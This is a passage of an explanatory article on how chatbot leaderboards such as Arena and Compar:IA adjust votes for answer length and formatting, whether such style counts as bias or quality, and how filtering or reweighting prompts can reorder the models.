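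The ratings before and after the formatting adjustment have a correlation of 0.985, but some models' ranks change a lot. Mistral Large falls from 3rd to 24th, Mistral Medium from 2nd to 15th, and Mistral Small from 9th to 33rd, while OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rises from 45th to 27th. The change in rating was statistically significant for 87 of the 116 models, including these four.

The team then adjusted for 13 features, adding length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure to the formatting features. This required complete measurements for both answers, which reduced the number of battles to 127,092. The correlation with the raw ratings fell to 0.931, and 36 of the 116 models moved by ten ranks or more. Mistral Large dropped 33 places and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dropped 48, while GPT-5.3 rose 43. Some of the extra movement comes from using the smaller set of battles, on which the formatting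 adjustment alone gives a correlation of 0.967.

The coefficients also changed. On the same 127,092 battles, bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning in the formatting-only regression and 11.0% higher odds in the full one, a drop from 32 rating points to 18. As with lists in LMSYS's regression, much of bold text's apparent advantage overlapped with that of other features.

Vocabulary variety has the largest positive coefficient in the full regression. The team measured it as the share of distinct words in a 50-word window that slides along the answer, so it is nearly independent of the answer's length. An increase of one standard deviation went with 16.8% higher odds of winning, or 27 points. A varied vocabulary may reflect elegant prose, but it may also reflect more specific terms and more facts, so an analyst who adjusts for bold text might not want to adjust for vocabulary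 variety.

The coefficients for bold text and vocabulary variety are also the most robust when the team restricts the data to random pairings, at 12.4% and 16.0%. The length coefficient is less robust, falling from 8.3% to 5.0%.

Compar:IA's public leaderboard adjusts for length and formatting by default, but visitors can switch the adjustment off. Zilinskas and colleagues did so on 27 July 2026, when the board ranked 112 models. GPT-5.3 was 47th without the adjustment and 1st with it. The adjustment moved Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15th to 27th, and left Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at 4th.

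Adjusting for formatting raised GPT-5.3 by 18 places in the research data, while the public board's adjustment, which also includes length, raised it by 46. The two sources cover different votes, so their ranks don't match exactly, but GPT-5.3's short answers probably explain more of its low raw rank than its plain formatting does. The team found no evidence that adjusted rankings agree better with capability benchmarks, so the new order isn't necessarily a correction, even though it places GPT-5.3 above Mistral Medium, as many people would expect.

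### How ratings can barely change while ranks change a lot

A correlation covers the whole range of ratings, so it can stay high even when style adjustment moves a model many places in a part of the leaderboard where many models have similar ratings. On Arena's default board of 18 November 2026, 238 points separate the first model from the 300th, but only 6 points separate the 33rd from the 51st.

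A rough calculation shows what a correlation of 0.985 permits. Let s be the standard deviation of the raw ratings across models and d the standard deviation of the shifts that the adjustment causes. If the shifts are unrelated to the raw ratings, the correlation between raw and adjusted ratings is:

r = 1 / √(1 + (d/s)²)

A correlation of r = 0.985 gives a typical shift of d = 0.18s, or about 18 points on a leaderboard where s is 100 points. The 33rd model on the Arena board has 1476 points, and losing 18 would drop it to around 65th if no other model's score changed. With a correlation of 0.931, the typical shift is 39 points, and losing that many would drop the same model to about 102nd.

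Readers can use either the raw or the adjusted ranking to tell a strong model from a weak one. In the French data, the raw and formatting-adjusted ratings favour different models in only 5.3% of battles. The rank changes matter more for comparing two leading models or listing a top ten, where the two rankings can differ.

The full French adjustment also barely improves predictions of the votes. The regression with formatting alone classifies 63.5% of them correctly, and the one with all 13 features classifies 64.2%. The adjustment can still change the rankings. If Mistral Large usually writes in bold, the regression can explain its wins by a high model coefficient, or by a lower one plus a bonus for bold text. Both explanations predict roughly the same winners, but they rank Mistral Large very differently.

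A change in points is easier to interpret than a change in rank, because a fall of 20 places can mean a large shift where scores are spread out or a trivial one where they are close together. Xiaomi's model ranked 20 places lower on Arena's default board than on its raw board, while its gap behind Google's Gemini 4 Argon grew by 7 points, from 35 to 42.

### Where the three platforms agree

On all three platforms, longer and more heavily formatted answers win more often, and adjusting for style lowers the ratings of the models that write them. The second result follows almost automatically from the first. On Compar:IA, the correlation between how heavily a model formats its answers and how much its rating changes is −0.98, which confirms only that the regression works as designed.

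Adjusting for style moves Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 8th on Showdown and from 5th to 12th on Compar:IA's public board. The two platforms have different users, different competing models and mostly different languages, so the model's long answers probably helped it on both.

Length has the largest coefficient on Arena and moves ranks the most on Showdown. In the full French regression it comes behind vocabulary variety and bold text, largely because that regression includes more features. When Zilinskas and colleagues added only length to the formatting features, which is close to LMSYS's list, length had the largest coefficient in the French data too.

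Analyses differ on which kind of formatting matters most. After adjusting for length, LMSYS found in 2024 that lists had a slightly larger coefficient than headers or bold text. In the full French regression, bold text has the largest coefficient by a wide margin, and the coefficient for lists isn't statistically significant. Liu also found the largest coefficient for bold text in Arena's 2025 data, and a slightly negative one for bullet points. Voters may have changed, or lists may have become so routine in model responses that they no longer stand out. The regressions also count these features differently, so the order is weak evidence of which formatting matters most.

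ChatGPT-4o stayed first on Arena in 2024 under every style adjustment, but adjusting for style moved Gemini 2.5 Pro out of first place on Showdown and moved GPT-5.3 from far down the list to first on Compar:IA.

Adjustment does not consistently favour one company either. It raised Claude 3 Opus on Arena in 2024 and the ordinary version of Claude Opus 4 on Showdown in 2025, perhaps because these models wrote plainly and lost votes for it. But in autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 did better against Muse Wonder on Arena's raw board than on the adjusted one. Companies change how their models write from one release to the next, so an adjustment that raised one model may lower its successor.

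Loading time is the one feature that only Showdown measured. The LMSYS and French regressions leave it out, so if voters on those sites also favour slower answers, the slower models' coefficients still include that advantage.

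## Is style a bias or a part of quality?

Style adjustment lifted GPT-5.3 to first place on Compar:IA. Whether that improved the ranking depends on why longer and more heavily formatted answers win.

Length and formatting may sway voters regardless of content. For example, a voter who skims both answers might pick the longer one with tidy headings because it looks better. Style would then be a bias, and adjusting for it would remove a distortion. But better answers may also be longer because they cover more of what the person asked. In that case, length is a mediator between a model's quality and its votes, so adjusting for it would remove some of that quality from the score.

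Even researchers who build corrections for length accept that the second reading may be partly right. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove the preference for length from reward models, but concedes that people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and that users sometimes explicitly ask for long answers. Zilinskas and colleagues consider both explanations for the French votes and conclude that they can't tell from their data how much each contributes.

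Which model comes out ahead can depend on how much of the length effect is bias. In the earlier worked example, removing all 26 points that length accounted for turned model A's 17-point lead into a deficit. An analyst who wants to remove only bias should subtract only the part of those 26 points that is bias. A stays ahead if that part is less than about two thirds of the total (17/26), but an analyst can't determine that share from the votes alone.

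### What would length confound?

If we are asking how the model affects votes, the length of its answers is a mediator, because the model affects length and length affects votes. It can't be a confounder, which would have to affect which model wrote the answer. This holds whether we treat length as a bias or as part of quality. The two views differ only on whether a model deserves credit for the votes it wins because of length.

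Length can be a confounder if the supposed cause of a preference is the substance of the answer. The training that makes a model accurate may also make it wordy, so comparing accurate answers with inaccurate ones partly means comparing long answers with short ones. This seems to be what LMSYS meant by calling length a confounder. But the style-adjusted regression contains no measure of substance. The adjusted model coefficient includes everything about a model that the style features miss, such as its accuracy, its humour and how often it refuses.

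Adjusting for a variable that the treatment itself changes can even reverse the estimated effect. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes style training that cut a model's responses to about a tenth of their former length. The researchers used an automatic detector to measure how the training affected disclosure. When they added response length to the regression, the estimated effect changed sign. They concluded that they had over-adjusted, so they removed length from the regression and ran a comparison in which they assigned target lengths to responses. Differences in assigned length reproduced most of the gap in disclosure. This shows that a change in length is enough to produce such a gap, but not that the training produced it that way.

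### Two rankings with two estimands

The raw ranking estimates which model people prefer, style included. This is the right quantity to estimate for someone who will use a chatbot without changing its settings. If voters like a model's long answers, that counts in the model's favour, whatever the reason.

The adjusted ranking estimates which model people would prefer if both wrote in the same style. That is closer to what a company needs if it imposes its own format, for example by limiting every help desk answer to 100 words. But the regression assumes the gap between two models is the same at any length, so the company would learn more by giving both models the 100-word limit and collecting new votes.

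Many readers want to know which model gives better content. The raw ranking estimates this only if voters ignore presentation, and the style-adjusted ranking does so only if the style features carry no useful content and everything else that wins votes is content. Style can also be a matter of taste. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found that Arena's voters differ mainly in their preferences for features such as verbosity, tone and formatting.

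### A worked answer and a clear table

Suppose someone wants to borrow 10,000 euros and asks which loan costs less in total, one at 5% interest over ten years or one at 6% over seven. One chatbot replies, "The seven-year loan." The other works out the monthly payments and shows that the totals are about 12,730 and 12,270 euros. Both answers are right, but the reader can check the second and see how much the shorter loan saves. Working through the steps may also have helped the second chatbot get the answer right.

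Equal style is hard to define here because the longer answer can't be cut to the length of the other answer without losing the calculation. Adjusting for length therefore removes quality from the comparison in this case. But the second chatbot could also have reached the same length with padding, by restating the question and wishing the borrower luck. The regression has one length coefficient, so it makes the same deduction for the calculation as for the padding.

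Tables are similar, because they are formatting that can also help a reader compare numbers. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,038 votes from a site where two AI agents analyse a user's data and each write a full report. They adjusted for the models and for nine features of the reports and the work behind them. Reports with one standard deviation more tables had 58% higher odds of winning, and those with one standard deviation more figures had 68% higher odds. The number of words made no detectable difference. Voters could give reasons for their choice, and did so in 1,751 comparisons, citing "More complete" in 61% of them and "Better charts" in 32%.

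The French votes also suggest that people reward formatting where it is useful. When Zilinskas and colleagues split the battles by task, extra code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding requests but 6.1% lower odds on writing requests. For translation, where bold text has little use, the estimate for bold was negative, though its interval included zero. The team sorted the prompts with keyword rules that it hadn't validated, so these figures are only suggestive.

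Good presentation can also hide weak work. Sun and colleagues had three AI judges assess 500 of their comparisons. In 37 of these, the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. The human voters chose the more correct report in only 40.5% of those cases, while the judges chose it in 68% to 78%. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the voters' rate is roughly 26% to 57%. The judges' higher rate is unsurprising, since they also decided which report was more correct.

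### Waiting time

Waiting time seems the easiest case to judge because it isn't part of the text. It would be a bias if, as Scale AI suspected, voters on Showdown took a long wait as a sign of careful thought.

Later evidence casts doubt on that explanation. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used days when congestion at a model's provider slowed the model's answers for reasons unrelated to the question. In about 80,000 Compar:IA votes, these delays brought no detectable advantage. The 95% interval for doubling the wait runs from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4. Scale AI later tested GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort and found that its rank fell as the effort rose, with or without style adjustment. The loading-time coefficient on Showdown may therefore reflect something else that slow answers have in common.

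The two results don't rule out a smaller role for perceived thoughtfulness. Chen and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Tan and colleagues in which people who waited 2 seconds for an answer to begin rated it as less thoughtful than did people who waited 9 or 20 seconds. However, that experiment delayed the start of the answer, whereas congestion lengthens the time until it finishes.

Whether a ranking should count waiting time also depends on the estimand. An analyst comparing the text that models write should remove its effect, while one comparing chatbots as services should count a long wait against a model. Votes are a poor measure of the harm from waiting, though, because when both answers are slow, the delay can't change which one wins but can still make people leave. On Compar:IA, doubling the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage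 points, from a base of 23%.

### Do adjusted rankings agree better with capability tests?

If style is mostly a bias, removing its effect might bring a ranking closer to tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their French rankings with seven such tests. The main one is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure from the research group Epoch AI. The other six cover narrower abilities, such as answering science questions, solving mathematics problems and coding. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

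| Benchmark | Models matched | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | −0.014 (−0.079 to +0.054) |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | −0.011 (−0.063 to +0.035) |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | −0.142 (−0.485 to +0.097) |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | −0.014 (−0.149 to +0.073) |
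| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | −0.049 (−0.367 to +0.209) |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | −0.036 (−0.314 to +0.199) |

The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, but every interval includes zero (FrontierMath's ends exactly there). All seven comparisons use the same two French rankings and overlapping sets of models, so seven drops out of seven is weaker evidence against chance than it would be from independent tests.

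Adjusting for all 13 features lowered the correlation on six of the seven benchmarks and raised it on the seventh, Aider Polyglot. On the Epoch index it fell to 0.635, a change of −0.081 with an interval from −0.199 to +0.005. Again, the interval for every benchmark includes zero.

The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.3, Mistral Medium and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the models readers would most like to check, because they have no match in the Epoch index. It therefore can't show whether GPT-5.3's rise was justified.

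Even with a larger sample, the benchmarks would mostly check whether a model reaches the right result. A model that explains its answers unusually well gains little on such tests, although people may have good reason to vote for it. Adjusting for style could therefore bring a ranking closer to the benchmarks by removing something readers value.

The formatting adjustment slightly raised the correlation with Arena's rankings, which are also based on votes, in all four comparisons. The intervals for these comparisons also include zero, and two of the four Arena rankings were already style-adjusted.

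### Why a correlation of −0.98 is not a validation

The correlation of −0.98 between a model's formatting and its change in rating on Compar:IA follows from the arithmetic of the regression. With a single formatting feature, the change in a model's coefficient is roughly:

change ≈ −g × (the model's average formatting − its opponents' average formatting)

The style coefficient g is the same for every model. If g is positive, adjusting for style lowers the scores of models that format more than their opponents, roughly in proportion to the difference in formatting. Plotting the score changes against this difference therefore gives points close to a straight line, whether g measures a bias, a real advantage or both.

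Suppose an analyst adjusted instead for the number of correct facts in each answer. Answers with more correct facts would presumably win more often, so the coefficient would be positive. The models that gave the most correct facts would fall furthest, and the correlation would again be close to −1, even though the analyst would have removed something that nearly everyone considers part of quality.

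In the French data, models that format more have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This would happen if formatting won undeserved votes, but also if better models organised their answers better.

The other pattern is that bold text was less strongly associated with winning in longer conversations. In the 13-feature regression, one standard deviation more bold text went with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% when they voted after several. The association with varied vocabulary changed little, from 16.2% after one exchange to 13.7% after several. Perhaps bold text impresses people at first glance and matters less once they know more about the models. But people choose whether to continue, so the difference may also arise because those who do have different questions or habits.

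### The same words, shown differently

An experiment can separate the two readings if it changes the presentation but not the content. Compar:IA accidentally ran something close to such an experiment. To save money, it began storing models' answers to opening prompts in March 2026. When someone entered a prompt that a model had recently answered, the site randomly chose whether to request a new answer or replay a stored one. Stored answers were meant to appear gradually, but a bug shortened the pauses in the replay. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new answer.

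Chen and colleagues analysed 1,005 decisive votes from conversations in which the draw could have led to a replay. Comparing answers to the same prompt, they found that a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4. For the 265 texts that had received decisive votes in both forms, the average win rate was 57% when the text appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once.

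Voters gave reasons that seemed to be about substance. When the same text appeared all at once, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. This weakens the evidence from voters' reasons on DSArena, because a person may honestly say a report won for being "more complete" when its presentation influenced that judgement.

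The experiment shows that presentation can change many votes even when the words stay the same. It doesn't show how much of the advantage of length or bold text is bias, because it didn't vary either one. The prompts were also unusual. Ten of them accounted for 62% of the answers that the draw could affect, and many were short questions, such as the capital of France.

### Longer answers for lawyers

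Length is harder to study this way, because adding words usually adds content. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse the usual link between length and quality. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate) and asked 51 lawyers to compare them. The lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons. But that answer was longer 99.3% of the time, so the lawyers might have been choosing the longer answer.

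For the follow-up, the team kept each excellent answer and generated a new version of the weaker one. They aimed to make the weaker answer longer than the excellent one by as many words as it had previously been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new weaker answer would have about 2,000. Twelve of the original lawyers then made 300 new judgements on pairs they had compared before.

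| Comparison | Judgements | Excellent answer wins, before | Excellent answer wins, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop is 26.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 41.1. Yang and colleagues divide the excellent answers' original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

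- Before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%
- After: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage, and the excellent answer would win about 57% of comparisons at equal length. The estimate is imprecise. The team puts the remaining share at 34%, with an interval from 6% to 57%.

The calculation assumes that reversing the length gap changes nothing else, but the weaker answers were new texts. With hundreds of extra words, they may have covered more legal points. The original instructions also defined quality partly as completeness and depth of analysis, both of which take space. The 66% could therefore be any mixture of bias and useful content, and the team says the experiment can't separate them.

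The study also had no comparison group of lawyers who judged unchanged pairs a second time, so some of the drop could come from lawyers changing their minds, although that alone is unlikely to explain a shift as large as 27 points.

In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the better answer 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. This small increase fits neither reading well. If the lawyers were rewarding extra words, or the extra substance that came with them, a larger difference should have raised the rate more. They may have noticed which answer was longer without paying much attention to how much longer it was.

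### The trials Arena promised

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang published an LMSYS article on style adjustment, which Arena republished as *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They acknowledged that "our analysis is still observational" and said they looked forward to running randomised trials on the effects of length and formatting.

None of the research posts Arena published between mid-November 2025 and mid-November 2026 announces such a trial. A June 2026 post describes a "causal" evaluation, but it ranks AI agents by a method that doesn't use pairwise votes. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues were still urging arenas to run controlled experiments on presentation.

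A trial of formatting would be fairly easy to run. In each battle, the site could show one of the two answers, chosen at random, with its bold formatting removed and its words unchanged. If bold formatting made no difference, the plain answers would win half the decisive votes. If removing it lowered an answer's chance of winning as much as the full French regression estimates for a one-standard-deviation drop in bold text, they would win about 47.4%. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% probability would take roughly 2,900 decisive votes, and Arena's text leaderboard draws on more than 9 million votes.

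An experiment on length would be harder to interpret. A site could add sentences that repeat what an answer already says and measure how many more votes the padded answers get. That would show whether voters reward padding, but not how much of the extra length in models' ordinary answers is padding. Someone would have to read the answers and judge what the extra words contribute to find that out.

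## What happens when prompts are filtered or reweighted?

Style adjustment keeps all the votes but changes the regression fitted to them. An analyst can also filter or reweight the prompts. This changes what is being estimated, because a ranking over all prompts describes preferences on the mix of questions people happened to type.

### Kinds of filter

Arena's best-known filter keeps only hard prompts. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) introduced it with seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A prompt counts as hard if it meets at least six. For example, "Hello" meets none, while a request for a hydroponic solution for growing lettuce, with precise amounts, meets six. Meta's Llama 3 70B labelled over a million prompts, and about 20% counted as hard. The smaller Llama 3 8B ranked close to an early GPT-4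 on all English prompts but dropped sharply on the hard ones.

Other filters select prompts by topic, language or length. *Chatbot Arena Categories*, by Li, Chiang and colleagues, explains that a keyword program picks out coding prompts and a language model picks out creative-writing prompts. Judged against labels from a second AI model, the creative-writing filter found 96.6% of the creative prompts, but a third of the prompts it selected weren't creative. The creative-writing ranking therefore includes many votes on other kinds of prompts.

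Analysts may also keep only single-turn conversations, limit repeated prompts, or remove conversations flagged as unsafe. Removing flagged conversations can remove refusals too. LMArena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covered 355,575 battles from 2024 and found that about 75% of each day's prompts differed significantly from any on earlier days, and that the repeats were largely greetings.

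Some filters depend on the models' responses as well as the prompt. Arena's coding filter, for example, also looks for code blocks in the responses, so a battle may count as coding because of what one of the models wrote. The language of an opening prompt, by contrast, is fixed before either model responds.

### The same votes with a different winner

Suppose people compare models A and B in 1,000 battles, 200 of them about coding. A wins 124 of the coding battles (62%) and 360 of the other 800 (45%). That makes 484 wins in total, so B leads by about 11 points on the Elo scale.

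An analyst at a software company wants coding to make up 50% of the ranking instead of 20%. The analyst counts each coding vote 2.5 times and every other vote 0.625 times:

- Coding: 124 × 2.5 = 310 wins for A out of 500.
- Everything else: 360 × 0.625 = 225 wins for A out of 500.
- Total: 535 wins for A out of 1,000.

A now leads by 24 points, though nobody has changed a vote. The models swap places when the coding share passes 29%.

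Reweighting also makes the result less precise, because 200 votes now determine half of it. A standard approximation of how many equally weighted votes would be as informative is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, or 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640. The confidence interval is therefore 25% wider than with equal weights. Filtering is reweighting with some weights set to zero, and keeping only the coding battles would make the interval more than twice as wide as with all the votes weighted equally.

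### How much rankings differ between topics

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 135,634 Arena battles among 53 models from April to July 2025. An AI model wrote a short description of each prompt, a program grouped the descriptions into 400 clusters, and the team organised the clusters into 53 topics, making some corrections by hand. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development.

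The team then ranked the models by win rate within each topic, leaving out ties, and compared each ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was 0.76 for simple factual queries, 0.70 for web front ends and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but 1st in maths, where it won 138 battles and lost 30.

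Some of this variation is noise. Win rates are uncertain for small topics, which lowers the correlation even if the models' true order is the same on every topic. A plain win rate, unlike the Bradley-Terry model, also ignores the strength of the opponents. But MiniMax-M1's maths record differs too much from its record on other topics to be chance. The z-score for the difference exceeded 8, which would be remarkable even as the largest of some 2,800 model-topic combinations.

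Arena's broader categories differ less in their rankings. In their article on categories, Li and colleagues found fairly high correlations between all the task rankings, and those for coding, maths and hard prompts were closer to one another than to the ranking for creative writing. Narrow topics can differ more from the average than broad ones, and they have fewer votes.

Jung and colleagues built an interface that updates the model ranking as users select topics and double the weight of some. Users can also read example prompts. Ten practitioners and researchers tried it in 45-minute sessions, each choosing among ten models for a particular job. One had thought Claude Opus was the best model but found Gemini Pro ahead on the topics that mattered to them. Another saw that Kimi had won every battle in a maths education category but disregarded this because there were so few battles.

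The study didn't test whether people ended up with better models. The team warns that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases. Because the ranking updates immediately, someone could also keep changing the weights until their preferred model comes first. Setting the weights before looking at the ranking would prevent that.

### How uncertain are rankings for particular prompts?

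Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, used the same release of Arena data, which has about 140,000 comparisons. They studied ten models and dropped ties. Arena attaches up to ten tags to each prompt, such as code, maths and creativity. In their version of the Bradley-Terry model, a model's strength depends on those tags:

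strength on a prompt = base strength + the model's adjustment for each tag on the prompt

The gap between two models can therefore vary from prompt to prompt. To find the range of ranks a model could plausibly hold, the team compares it with each of the other nine, using intervals widened to account for the nine comparisons. If two models are clearly stronger and three are clearly weaker, the model's rank could be anything from 3 to 7.

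The table gives estimated ranks for prompts with a single tag, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Problem-solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (1–8) | 7 (2–9) | 5 (2–9) | 4 (1–8) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1–1) | 9 (6–10) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 2 (1–8) |

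Across all ten models and ten tags, the intervals cover an average of 6.75 of the ten possible ranks. Only two of the 100 intervals contain a single rank. Most differences between these category rankings could therefore be due to chance, but not all of them. Grok-4's intervals for specificity and problem-solving don't overlap, and neither do Qwen-Max's for code and specificity.

Real prompts usually have several tags, so a ranking for prompts tagged only as specific is partly an extrapolation. The team also estimated ranks for realistic combinations of tags. On complex coding prompts with six tags, Qwen-Max came 2nd, with an interval from 1 to 3, and Grok-4 came last. On creative prompts, Grok-4 came first and Qwen-Max came 9th, with an interval from 4 to 10. Both of Grok-4's intervals contained only one rank, so a buyer could reasonably act on that reversal.

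Filtering by prompt length can leave almost no information about how models rank. The team ranked five models at different prompt lengths, using an older set of about 55,000 Arena comparisons. For prompts of 14 to 88 tokens, the votes were enough to determine first, second and last place. At 500 tokens, where Arena's "long query" category starts, the votes were consistent with any rank even for Vicuna 7B, a small early model that was clearly last on short prompts. Beyond about 1,127 tokens, this was true of all five models.

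### How many rankings would be enough?

A handful of rankings may be able to represent all prompts even if one can't. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) fitted 389 Bradley-Terry rankings to Arena data on 52 models. One ranking used all the votes, and each of the others used only votes from a particular language, language family, task or combination of these. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the actual winner at least a set probability of winning, such as 65%. An algorithm then searched for a small set of rankings that together covered nearly all the votes. Five rankings covered over 96% of them, while the global ranking covered 21% at the same threshold.

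This doesn't show that voters fall into five groups, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicts it, whoever cast it. A ranking with huge gaps between the models and the same ranking upside down would together cover every vote, because every vote agrees with one of the two, but nobody could use the pair to predict a vote. One of the team's sets of five consists of rankings for Thai, Dutch creative prompts, Japanese maths, Arabic coding and Romanian domain knowledge, so a vote on an English prompt counts as covered if the Thai ranking happens to fit it.

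Small groups make the problem worse. A group needed only 50 votes to get its own ranking, which is fewer than the number of models. A regression can fit so few votes almost perfectly by giving the models extreme strengths. The team also measured coverage on the same votes it had used for fitting. A fairer test would use new votes, choose a ranking for each one in advance based on the vote's language and task, and check how well that ranking predicts the vote.

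The team also reports that roughly 70% of decisive votes cancel out against an opposite vote on the same pair of models. This much cancellation is normal when models are close. If A beats B by 65 votes to 35, the 35 losses cancel 35 of the wins, so 70 of the 100 votes cancel out. The leading models are also slightly further apart than the team calculates, because it equates a 50-point lead with a 53% chance of winning, while the usual Elo conversion gives 57%.

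The evidence that language matters is stronger. The top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average between the global ranking and the rankings for language families, and Grok-4 ranked last of 52 models for Afro-Asiatic languages. Gaps between models were also larger in rankings by language than in rankings by task or for random groups of votes. If the random groups were as small as the language groups, chance alone can't explain the larger gaps.

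### Filters also change the style adjustment

A filter can change the style coefficients as well as the models' raw strengths. In the French Compar:IA data, 88.7% of people voted after a single exchange. Zilinskas and colleagues let each formatting coefficient differ between these single-turn battles and the longer ones. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

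| Feature | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +30.1% | +7.4% |
| Headers | +11.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +9.0% | +7.8% |
| Code blocks | +5.0% | +0.8% |
| Emoji | +2.4% | +6.0% |

All the differences except the one for lists are statistically significant. If a model uses one standard deviation more bold text than its rivals, the adjustment would lower its score by about 46 points on a single-turn leaderboard but only about 12 on a multi-turn one. A single coefficient fitted to all battles mostly reflects the single-turn ones, so it probably overcorrects the longer conversations.

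The association also varies by subject. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 63.7% higher odds of winning on politics and government, 43.9% on law, 36.0% on health and 15.0% on education. These estimates limit extreme values, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. The smaller subjects have wide intervals, three of which include zero, so their exact order means little. Suggestive estimates by task ranged from 38.9% higher odds for advice to 11.8% lower odds for translation. An analyst who filters by topic or task should re-estimate the style coefficients on the remaining votes. On Arena in 2024, Claude 3 Opus's gains from style adjustment also differed between all prompts and hard prompts.

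People choose whether to continue a conversation before voting, so the smaller figure for multi-turn battles doesn't show that they stop caring about bold text as they learn more about the models. Some visitors may skim, prefer bold text and vote at once, while others read carefully, ignore formatting and ask a second question. Bold text would then matter less in longer conversations even if continuing never changed anyone's mind. People may also vote immediately when one answer looks clearly better, perhaps because of its formatting, and continue only when the choice is close.

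Zilinskas and colleagues therefore treat the contrast as descriptive. It barely changed when they let the formatting coefficients vary by topic, so differences in subject don't seem to explain it. Habits, goals and the quality of the first answers still could. A site could test these explanations by randomly asking some people to vote after one exchange and others after three, although it would have to account for people who left early.

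### Who decides which prompts count?

The argument for filtering is that some votes don't show which answer is correct. Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 prompts that were only greetings. People picked a winner in 79% of the battles with those prompts, even though the answers often barely differed.

Maths problems allow a more direct check. The team had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the answers to problems with a definite solution, and kept 2,143 battles in which the two markers agreed. In 23% of these battles only one answer was right, and voters chose it 74% of the time, though the other 26% may include ties. Both answers were right in 67%, and voters still picked a winner in 56% of those.

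Filtering can also make models easier to tell apart. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* compares 250 prompts chosen by a hard-prompt filter with 250 random ones, all from a large collection of ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. Its ranking from the filtered prompts had a correlation of 0.915 with Arena's human ranking, compared with 0.455 for its ranking from the random prompts. This is good evidence that hard prompts help an AI judge, but it doesn't show that people judge hard prompts well.

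One objection to filtering is that whoever writes the filter decides which prompts count. The same work describes a cluster of prompts about flirty texting that scored low on its quality criteria, but someone who wants help with a text message has a real use for a chatbot. Voters may also be least able to check the answers to hard prompts. In the maths battles, Jung and colleagues noticed that people chose wrong answers on problems with complex formulas or precise calculations. Where a question has a definite answer, marking the answers would address the problem better than collecting votes on harder questions.

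One way to judge a filter is to check whether it changes the order of the models. If the removed votes were random and spread evenly across the models, removing them would widen the gaps between models but leave their order roughly the same. A filter that reorders the models has either removed real preferences or left too few votes to rank them reliably. In LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024), removing duplicates, about 9% of the prompts, hardly changed the win rate of Llama 3 70B, which was then near the top of Arena. But its win rate fell faster than those of other top models as prompts met more of the hardness criteria. Its rank therefore depended on how much weight easy prompts were given, and the votes can't determine the right weight.

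## What happens when raters are weighted differently?

An analyst can filter which prompts count toward a ranking, and can also give some voters more weight than others. Either choice can reverse the ranking even though the votes stay the same.

### Who votes

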